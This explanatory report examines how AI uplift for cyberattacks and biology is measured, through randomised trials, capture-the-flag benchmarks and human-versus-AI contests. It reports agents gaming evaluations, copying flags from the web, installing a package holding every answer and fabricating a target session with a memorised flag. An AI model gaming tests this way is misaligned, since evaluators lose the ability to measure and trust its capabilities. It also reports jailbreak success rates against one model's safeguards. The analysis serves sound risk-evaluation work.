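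A lag of months can also correspond to a very large difference in scores. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 percent on a test of building exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same test. With a 44-point gap, the closed models would still show a great deal of uplift over a moving baseline. But building exploits is a different skill from combining public tools, for which the gap could be larger or smaller.

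The strongest free model overall may also be a poor choice for a cyber comparison. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company described as its most capable open-weight model of that size. An evaluator who picked this model for its general ability would overstate the tested system's uplift, because the model's hacking ability had been weakened. GLM-5.3 looks like a better choice. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

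Safeguards complicate the comparison further because a model may refuse to help attackers with tasks it is able to do. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in the result. But AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. A closed model that outperforms GLM-5.3 when tested without safeguards could still be less useful to a criminal if its safeguards make it refuse to help. An evaluator therefore has to say whether an uplift figure describes the model's underlying ability or the version that the public can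 use.

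## Comparing people with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give an AI system to some people, withhold it from others and compare how far each group gets. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, this is a randomised controlled trial, the method used to test drugs. The trials published so far seem to contradict each other. Novices with AI did several times better than novices without it on computer-based biology problems, but they were no more likely to complete a long laboratory procedure. In a trial of simulated cyberattacks, the advantage of novices with AI was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

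### How a trial produces an estimate

Researchers first need participants who can stand in for the attackers they are worried about. They can match skills fairly well, for example by accepting only people with little laboratory experience, but motivation is harder to match. A student paid by the hour may give up on a server that a criminal expecting a ransom would keep attacking. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees mostly recruited people who were easy to reach, through partner organisations, social media or targeted invitations.

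Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in skill, patience and everything else that affects the result. Without it, even a very large comparison can mislead. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams each attempted at least one challenge. The AI teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and people who can connect an agent to a contest platform may be better hackers anyway.

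The task should be one that people without AI sometimes complete and sometimes fail. The time limit alone can change the result. An AI system that only makes people faster will raise the success rate if the deadline is tight, but not if everyone has weeks to spare. Careful researchers choose the main outcome measure before they see any data, so that they can't pick whichever measure came out best. They also hide from graders which participants had AI.

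Finally, the researchers estimate the uplift and its uncertainty. If a share *a* of the AI group succeeds and a share *c* of the comparison group, with *n* people in each, the uplift is *a* − *c*, and its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly

(*a* − *c*) ± 1.96 × √[(*a*(1 − *a*) + *c*(1 − *c*)) / *n*].

Suppose 15 of 50 people succeed with AI and 10 of 50 succeed without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 27. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but the upper end would mean that AI more than doubles the success rate. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. If the true uplift were 10 points, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in five.

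*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for reporting such results. Researchers state the participants, the task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the comparison condition and the study period, and note that claims beyond this scope need more evidence. The guidelines also set a stricter standard for new claims, a *p*-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI made no difference.) A trial would need about 70 percent more participants to meet this standard with the same statistical power, and few uplift trials have enough even for the usual standard.

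### The RAND trial of simulated attacks

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial of this kind on hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in May. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges made up three complete attack chains of differing difficulty. To study attackers below expert level, the researchers compared novices with more technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

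Half the participants could use AI, and the other half were in control groups without it. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the same team (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the trial used the models as chatbots and had eight hours for the harder challenges. A chatbot can suggest which tool to use next, but the person has to install it, run it, understand the output and use the result in the next step. The trial therefore measured how well advice helps people orchestrate an attack themselves.

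The uplift in completing a whole attack chain was generally not statistically significant at any skill level. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues suggest, on what they describe as limited evidence, that this may be skill-levelling, where AI helps the least skilled people most. Other studies have also found this effect.

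Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Novices gained the most from AI on the first questions in each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gives beginners some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, and contrast it with an "execution" boost across all the tasks.

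Safeguards also slowed some participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40 percent of that half, about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial measured the effect of models with safeguards in place, and a group that had removed the safeguards might have gained more.

### What the lack of a significant result can hide

The lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that AI gave no uplift. So few people in either group completed the harder chains that there was hardly any difference to measure (a floor effect). If AI tripled the completion rate from 1 percent to 3 percent, researchers would need more than 750 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The trial had only 157 participants altogether, so even a tripling would probably not have been statistically significant.

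The easiest chain avoided a floor effect, but splitting the participants by skill made the groups small. For illustration, suppose there were 39 novices with AI and 39 without, and that 20 percent of those without it completed the chain. An uplift of 18 points would then have a confidence interval from about −2 to 38, and a trial of that size would detect a true effect of 18 points less than half the time. The uplifts for novices and technical participants differ by 13 points, but on similar assumptions the uncertainty in that difference would be nearly 30 points either way, so a government couldn't safely conclude that AI helps novices more than it helps people with some training.

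Participants may also have used the AI badly. People who have never attacked a network don't know which details a model needs to diagnose a failure, and they can't easily tell a good answer from one that only sounds plausible. In a trial of novices, this is partly a valid result, since real novices have the same problem. But a real attacker can practise for months or download software that someone else built around a model, and participants couldn't do either in eight hours.

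The models were also at least nine months old when the results were published, dating from August 2025 or earlier. Sperisen and colleagues found that agents available in April 2026 could solve all the same challenges. The trial remains useful evidence about what people could do with chatbots in 2025, but citing it in late 2026 to show that AI gives novices little help with hacking would mean applying it to a different kind of system.

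### Following people through each stage

A single pass-or-fail result is a particularly poor measure of orchestration because different kinds of help can produce the same completion rate. In a hypothetical six-stage chain, 40 percent of novices without AI get through the first stage and 60 percent of those remaining get through each later one, so about 3 percent finish. One AI system raises the first-stage rate to 80 percent but leaves the later rates unchanged. Another doesn't help with the first stage but raises the rate at each later stage from 60 to 69 percent. Each system doubles the completion rate to about 6 percent, and a trial with 80 people in each group would probably detect neither change.

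Stage-by-stage results would distinguish the two systems. The first helps beginners get started. The second is closer to orchestration because it keeps helping people use the result of one stage in the next. The RAND results look more like the first pattern, which suggests that the chatbots were better at helping novices start than at helping them coordinate a long operation. However, few novices reached the later stages, so the trial had less data on those stages, which matter most for orchestration.

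How researchers divide a chain of steps into questions can also change what they measure. Intermediate questions make progress easier to record, but each one hints at what to look for next, which leaves participants with and without AI less to plan themselves. This probably reduces the advantage of an AI system that is good at planning. To measure orchestration, a trial could give half the participants only the final goal and the other half the intermediate questions, then compare the uplift in the two versions.

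Another mistake is to compare only the people who reach a given stage. If AI helps weaker participants reach stage four, the AI group at that stage will be less skilled on average than the few who got there without it. AI could then appear useless or harmful from stage four onwards. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the share of everyone originally assigned to each group who passed each stage. They can also start some participants partway through the chain, give them the results of the earlier stages, and again randomly assign who has AI.

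Completion time also matters, because an operator who finishes in half the time can attack twice as many targets. This kind of scaling was central to Anthropic's argument about the GTG-1002 campaign. But RAND's figure of 2.2 times covers only novices who completed a challenge, so it has the same problem of comparing different people. Suppose two novices out of ten finish without AI, in three hours each. With AI, those two take 90 minutes each, and three weaker novices also finish, in seven hours each. The average among finishers rises from 3 hours to 4.8, although nobody became slower.

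A better calculation includes everyone and assigns the full time limit to anyone who doesn't finish. With a limit of eight hours, the average in the same example falls from 7.0 hours to 6.4, which correctly shows an improvement. RAND's estimate for finishers could therefore be too low or too high, depending on which people the AI helped to finish.

### A laboratory trial with a low completion rate

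Biologists have published more detail on a similar problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

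An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being assigned to a group. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI answers in search results, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that stop dangerous requests), which made refusals less of a problem than in the RAND trial. The staff assessing the work didn't know who had produced it.

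The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI making completion about two and a half times as likely.

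The researchers had planned the trial expecting much higher success rates, 18.8 percent with the internet and 40.4 percent with AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, whose forecasts came to 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the AI group. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent.

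Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means the effect the planners or forecasters had in mind, because the top of the interval corresponds to a completion rate of about 17 percent with AI. But a doubling from a low base is still quite possible, and someone worried about rare catastrophes might well call that large.

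There were some signs that AI helped with individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of significance (*p* = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues counted only the people who attended nearly every session, the difference became significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 percent. The comparison that includes everyone is safer to rely on, because people chose whether to keep attending after they were randomly assigned, and AI may have affected who stayed.

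On the cell-growing task, the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average, by a calculation that includes the people who never succeeded. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear in every step and those who do well at one step tend to do well at the next. A pooled analysis, which the researchers designed after seeing how few people had finished, estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results most likely reflect a modest benefit, but it is still possible that there was none.

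Trials like this are slow to run. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers wrote that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that AI companies launched four new frontier models during it. Some of those models reached the participants partway through, so "AI access" meant something different in the last fortnight than in the first. The organiser recommends running a trial about twice a year to check the quicker automated tests that companies use for each release. That schedule seems sensible for models that a company can later restrict, but the results would come too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

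### Large gains on computer-based problems

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much bigger effect on tasks done without a laboratory. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, and compared people who could use several leading models with people who had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5 percent with only the internet and over 17 percent with the models. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.

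The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten participants from outside science and engineering did most of the written problems, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed order. Another 47 with programming experience typically did one long task each, either with or without AI. Ten people answering many questions provide less independent evidence than the number of answers suggests. Still, the AI users did better on seven of the eight problem sets, and a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

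The exception was a long virology design task, on which AI users scored 0.534 and the others 0.582, which the researchers treat as no real difference. Both groups had received the published paper that the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of the AI's advantage, because participants had to read the right source but not find it. If they are right, much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding knowledge. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this task is weak evidence. On a multi-step coding task, by contrast, AI users scored 0.778 and the others 0.167.

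The models often scored higher alone than novices using them did. On one molecular biology set, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices using AI averaged 0.253. Novices using AI sometimes did better than the models alone, as on a set of very hard general questions, where they scored 0.278 and the best model scored 0.211. Refusals seem to have hindered them little, since 89.6 percent of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

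### Wrong advice, missing skill or poor integration

Many people took the laboratory results as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain through hands-on work and can't easily get from text. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) likewise treats skill in carrying out complex procedures as one of the main barriers for novices. The need for tacit knowledge would explain why AI helped so much with tasks on a computer and so little in the laboratory. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that a chatbot can only describe.

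However, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that much of the trouble in one task began before participants needed any hands-on skill. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Participants in this task had to choose materials and a method before doing any physical work. They needed only a computer to make that choice, so a good model should have been able to help.

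The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of the 77 completed the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. When the researchers went by what people actually used in their last attempt, the numbers fell as follows:

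| Point reached in the DNA assembly task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 12 (41 percent) succeeded, about twice the rate that the original count implied. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who planned correctly were probably more capable in general. The researchers also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial could therefore show more uplift even if novices were just as clumsy.

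Wrong advice seems to explain much of the failure in that task, but not all of it, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. A lack of hands-on skill can't fully explain the results either. AI showed the clearest sign of helping with growing cells, which depends heavily on practical technique. Almost none of the RAND participants finished the harder attack chains, even though they needed no laboratory skills.

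The remaining possibility is poor integration, the failure to turn separate pieces of correct help into finished work. Some evidence supports this. About half of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. In the laboratory, people who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Someone who has the right materials on the bench but uses the wrong ones has certainly failed to put some of the pieces together. But poor knowledge and poor organisation can lead to the same mistake, and it isn't always possible to tell from a transcript which was the cause.

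The Active Site trial also left out much of the integration that a real project would require. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and separated the work into distinct tasks, so participants never had to combine them into a complete process. To tell the three explanations apart, a future trial could add a group that receives advice checked by experts. If that group did much better than the AI group, wrong advice would be the main problem. If it still failed, the researchers could give some participants a skilled technician and others a project manager, and see which helped more.

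### When people refuse to work without AI

All of these trials need people who are willing to work without AI, and they are becoming harder to find. This problem is best documented in software development. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers submitted tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and collected data on more than 800 tasks.

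This time the AI seemed to save time, but METR (2026) doesn't trust the figures. Tasks took returning developers an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new recruits 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). More developers than before had declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

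Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who did join said they were holding back some tasks. One said they avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Holding back the tasks that suit AI can make the measured time saving too low. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 percent. If she withholds four of the five tasks that suit AI, the saving on the remaining six is about 8 percent.

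In the hacking and biology trials, researchers set the tasks, so participants couldn't hold back the ones that suited AI. They could still break the rules or decline to take part. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The larger risk is that the heaviest AI users won't enrol. A hacker who has organised all her work around agents has the most to lose from being assigned to the control group, and a government would most like to measure uplift in people like her.

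METR is considering fixed tasks and shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. It has also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power. For hacking, researchers could give the control group an older or weaker model instead of none. Experienced AI users would probably be more willing to accept that, but the trial would no longer measure the total uplift from AI.

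## What capture-the-flag scores leave out

A capture-the-flag benchmark usually tests AI agents on their own, so it doesn't need volunteers willing to work without AI. Its makers collect challenges, often from past security contests, and package each one with a description, files and sometimes a small vulnerable server. They give the agent tools and a limit on money, time or steps. The agent solves a challenge by submitting the right flag, and its score is the share of challenges it solves. Cybench, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, according to *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026). Like most of these benchmarks, it uses the "Jeopardy" format, in which each challenge stands alone and tests one area, such as cryptography, web security or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

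Evaluators like this design because it is cheap and a program can grade answers by comparing two strings. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges, with each attempt capped at $3 of model use. Together they can't have cost much more than $4,300, whereas the Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Evaluators can also give the same challenges to next year's model and compare the scores.

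### What a single challenge doesn't test

A CTF player knows that a way in exists, so it is always worth trying a little longer, whereas an attacker facing an unfamiliar server must decide when to give up without knowing whether there is one. Testers can design exercises without that guarantee. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a test that sets a goal on real software or hardware without planting any weakness. OpenAI's Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38 percent.

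Each challenge is also isolated, so the agent starts with everything it needs and carries nothing forward. In a real intrusion, a password found in the first hour may not be useful until the ninth. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the main security benchmarks and found that none covered exploit chaining (using several weaknesses in succession) or command and control (directing machines the attacker has already taken over). Both depend heavily on integration and sequencing, so a benchmark without them can miss most of what orchestration contributes.

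Nobody defends the target in an ordinary challenge, so an agent can make thousands of noisy guesses without consequences. Evasion, the skill of getting past defences, is one of three categories of short task that Irregular tests. Astra averaged 52 percent on evasion and 100 percent in the other two categories. Some contests have live opponents, with each team protecting its own machines while attacking the others'. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), leading models succeeded 20 to 40 percent of the time in this format, although they scored about 70 percent on questions of security knowledge. An opponent who fights back clearly makes the work harder, but the size of the gap means little because those models are now old and the two tests are very different.

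Finding a flag is also an unusually clear goal. An attacker on a company's network must work out, say, which three of 50,000 files are worth stealing, and must check without outside confirmation whether a discovery is real. In a CTF benchmark, the grading program checks every flag for the agent, and a wrong one typically carries little penalty. The score therefore doesn't reflect errors like the invented findings that slowed down the GTG-1002 operators.

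A benchmark score without a comparison condition measures ability, not uplift. If an agent solves 80 percent of a set of challenges and an ordinary scanner with a few scripts solves 60 percent, the agent has added much less than its score suggests. Running the scanner and scripts would take almost no effort, but published results usually don't include that comparison.

### From ten stages to one attack

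Suppose an agent takes ten separate tests, one for each stage of an intrusion, and passes each 90 percent of the time. If it gets one attempt at each stage and the failures are independent, it will complete the whole attack about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Without those assumptions, the same ten scores are compatible with very different completion rates.

| What happens when the ten stages are joined | Chance of completing the attack |
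|---|---|
| One attempt at each stage, independent failures | 35% |
| Two attempts at each stage, all independent | 90% |
| Two attempts at each stage, but every failure is due to a missing skill | 35% |
| Unlimited independent attempts, but defenders stop the attack after a quarter of failures | 76% |
| The same tenth of targets defeats the agent at every stage | 90% |
| A different tenth of targets defeats the agent at each stage | 0% |
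| Earlier mistakes cut success at the last nine stages to 80 percent | 12% |

With *r* independent attempts at each of *n* stages, the chance of finishing is

[1 − (1 − *p*)ʳ]ⁿ,

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. A second attempt raises each stage from 90 to 99 percent, which is why the total rises so far. The agent has to recognise which stage failed and repeat only that one. If it started again from the beginning, two complete attempts would give it only a 58 percent chance.

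Alternative methods raise an agent's chance of success, as retries do, and they help most at a bottleneck. If each of three independent methods has a 10 percent chance of getting an agent past a stage, an agent that can try all three has a 27 percent chance. Public tools supply many such methods, and choosing among them after a failure is part of orchestration. A test that allows only one method would not measure the benefit of having alternatives.

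Retries don't help an agent that fails because it lacks a skill, since it will fail the same way again. They can also get the agent detected when someone is watching, as in the fourth row of the table. A CTF benchmark that allows retries without penalty is closer to the case in the second row.

Failures at different stages may also be linked. Some organisations run their whole network badly, so an agent that gets through the first stage will probably get through the rest, and multiplying the stage scores makes the agent look too weak. Other organisations may each have one strong defence, at different stages, in which case multiplying the scores makes the agent look too strong. In the extreme case, the agent passes each individual stage on nine targets out of ten but still fails at some stage on every target.

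The last row of the table describes a problem that separate tests hide because each stage starts from clean, prepared material. In a real attack, the agent has to start from its own earlier work. If it misreads a network diagram at the second stage, it may spend the next three stages attacking the wrong machine.

### Irregular's short tasks and long scenarios

Irregular's evaluation of Astra included both kinds of test. Its Atomic Challenges are short, well-defined tasks, and Astra solved 20 of 22 (91 percent) at least once. Its CyScenarioBench tests multi-stage operations that require the model to plan, adapt and recover from failures, and Astra's average success rate was 59 percent. The gap between the two figures doesn't show how much Astra's success falls when stages are combined, because the first counts tasks solved at least once and the second is an average success rate.

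However, Irregular calculated the two figures differently. One counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, while the other is an average success rate. An agent that succeeds one time in four, for example, has a 76 percent chance of solving a task at least once in five independent attempts. Astra solved 9 of the 10 long scenarios at least once, so by that measure it did about equally well on both tests. Its average success rate on the long scenarios was lower than its 100 percent in two categories of short task but higher than its 52 percent for evasion.

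The difference between the two scenario figures may matter more than the difference between scenarios and short tasks. Astra completed nearly all the scenarios at least once but failed in about two out of five attempts. An attacker who can keep retrying against one target would care mainly about whether the agent ever succeeds, while someone with one chance at each of thirty organisations would care about the average success rate.

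GPT-6 Astra improved on OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, much more on the scenarios than on the short tasks. On the short tasks, average success rose from 94 to 100 percent in simulated network attacks, from 85 to 100 percent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 51 to 52 percent in evasion. On the scenarios it rose from 27 to 59 percent, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the number solved at least once rose from six to nine. Modest gains on short tasks can accompany such a large gain on long ones because success rates multiply across stages. If every scenario had ten equally hard, independent stages, raising success at each stage from 88 to 95 percent would produce roughly this gain. Irregular's scenarios surely aren't that uniform, and there are only ten of them, but an evaluator who looked only at the short tasks would have badly underestimated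 the change.

### Saturated tests and memorised answers

Several CTF benchmarks have become saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. Zhuo and colleagues gave 55 percent as the best Cybench result in February 2026. That June, Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete every task. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI companies fund. OpenAI dropped its own CTF suite from Astra's evaluation because it was saturated. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

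A high score can also come from memory, because contest players publish their solutions and a model may have seen them in training. This problem is known as contamination. Lee and colleagues found that agents solved 14.4 percent of challenges in an older benchmark, NYU CTF Bench, but only 6.3 percent in live contests, whose solutions had not been published. The live challenges may have been harder, but when the researchers told the agents not to use anything they remembered about the old challenges, two models' average success rate fell from 13.6 to 9.7 percent.

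Agents can also look up the answers during the test. Lee and colleagues gave one agent web search, and its score on the old benchmark rose from 12.6 to 24.1 percent. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag directly. In one case, it installed a software package that contained the answer to every challenge. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated security testing, describes a model that makes up a session without ever contacting the target, inventing the target's replies and finishing with a flag it has memorised.

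Other evidence suggests that memory matters less than these cases imply. *AICrypto* (2025) compared 85 cryptography challenges that had official solutions online with 65 that didn't, and models tended to do worse on those with solutions. Organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to difficult challenges, so this doesn't rule out memorisation. Milner and colleagues looked for recalled flags more directly. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning. Human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of these flags and remembered only nine.

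Milner and colleagues were more concerned about flags that agents had found without showing the skill under test, perhaps because a file exposed the answer. They used AI judges to reconstruct each attempt, and security researchers who reviewed a sample agreed with about 90 percent of the judges' verdicts. Agents had demonstrably exploited the target in only 62 to 87 percent of the attempts that obtained the flag, depending on the benchmark. Counting only those attempts lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 percent and changed the ranking considerably. This count is probably a little too strict, since it also excludes flags that a model correctly worked out in its reasoning.

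A recent example is *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The agent receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, then tries to build a working exploit. Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI suspected that exposure to old vulnerabilities had inflated the result. In one case described in its system card, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from its training, and used that one to take control of the program.

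OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the score fell to 39 percent. Memorisation probably explains part of the drop, but the tests also differ in other ways. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100 percent. The new test also includes official releases of Chrome, while the original uses V8 on its own.

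The scoring seems to differ as well. The original gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely. With 20 flaws, the share exploited at least once would be a multiple of 5 percent, so the 39 percent is presumably an average over attempts. If all 20 flaws were equally difficult, an agent with that average would exploit about 92 percent of them at least once in five attempts. If it always succeeded on the same eight and always failed on the other twelve, the figure would stay near 40 percent. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to show which case is closer, so the 61-point gap shouldn't be read as the share of Astra's ability that came from memory.

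The newer test separates the models better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent on the original test, about four-fifths of Astra's score. On the recent flaws it scored 5.5 percent, or 11.5 percent when OpenAI relaxed a limit on the number of steps. Even the higher score is less than a third of Astra's. Astra also solved 88 percent of the tasks on the first attempt in a reverse-engineering test made from private programs that it can't have seen in training.

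### Contests between AI-assisted and human-only teams

Contests provide the human comparison that most CTF benchmarks lack. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and competitions, held a contest between 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, published in March 2026, reports as its headline result that the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams.

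The same contest also produced much smaller ratios. AI-assisted teams were about 1.6 times as likely as human-only teams to complete at least one challenge (87 AI-assisted teams and 441 human-only teams did so). Among teams that completed something, the AI-assisted ones solved 27 percent of the challenges and the others 16 percent, a ratio of 1.7. Hack The Box got 3.2 by calculating a ratio for each challenge and averaging them, so that the most popular challenges wouldn't dominate. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved. Suppose 40 percent of AI-assisted teams and 20 percent of human-only teams solve one challenge, while 6 percent and 1 percent solve another. The average of the two ratios is 4, but the AI-assisted teams have solved only 2.2 times as many challenges per team.

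These ratios don't estimate the effect of AI, because teams chose whether to use it. In a hypothetical example, strong teams solve 30 percent of challenges and weak teams solve 10 percent, with or without AI. If 70 percent of the AI-assisted teams are strong but only 20 percent of the others are, the two groups will average 24 and 14 percent. The ratio is 1.7, the same as in the real contest, even though AI provides no uplift in the example. Selection could also have made the ratios understate the benefit, if software developers with little hacking experience entered to try out their agents.

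Comparing teams of similar rank doesn't isolate AI's effect, because AI affects rank. Hack The Box found that the solve-rate advantage of teams using AI shrank to a ratio of 1.69 among the top 5 percent of teams, and concluded that AI makes elite teams faster but not much more capable. But if AI lifts a mediocre team into the top 5 percent, the analysis compares that team with excellent human players, and the advantage looks smaller than it is. Strong human teams also solve more of the challenges, which leaves less room for a high ratio. The comparison may also involve very few teams, since 5 percent of 120 is six.

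The same caution applies to the weaker teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that low-ranked AI-assisted teams were 12.5 percent slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. AI may have slowed these teams down, or they might have solved nothing without it.

The best human-only team completed all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team completed 32. A human-only team could therefore still win in November 2025, but there were 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted ones, and the best team from a much larger group will usually beat the best from a smaller one when the groups are otherwise similar.

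The 2026 evidence has the same weakness. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in a later contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an account for an AI agent. Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that "the people who least needed help were the ones who brought it." Hack The Box warns that the association doesn't prove that agents improved performance. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2 percent of the flags, but people could also have used AI under their own accounts, so teams without an agent account may have used AI too.

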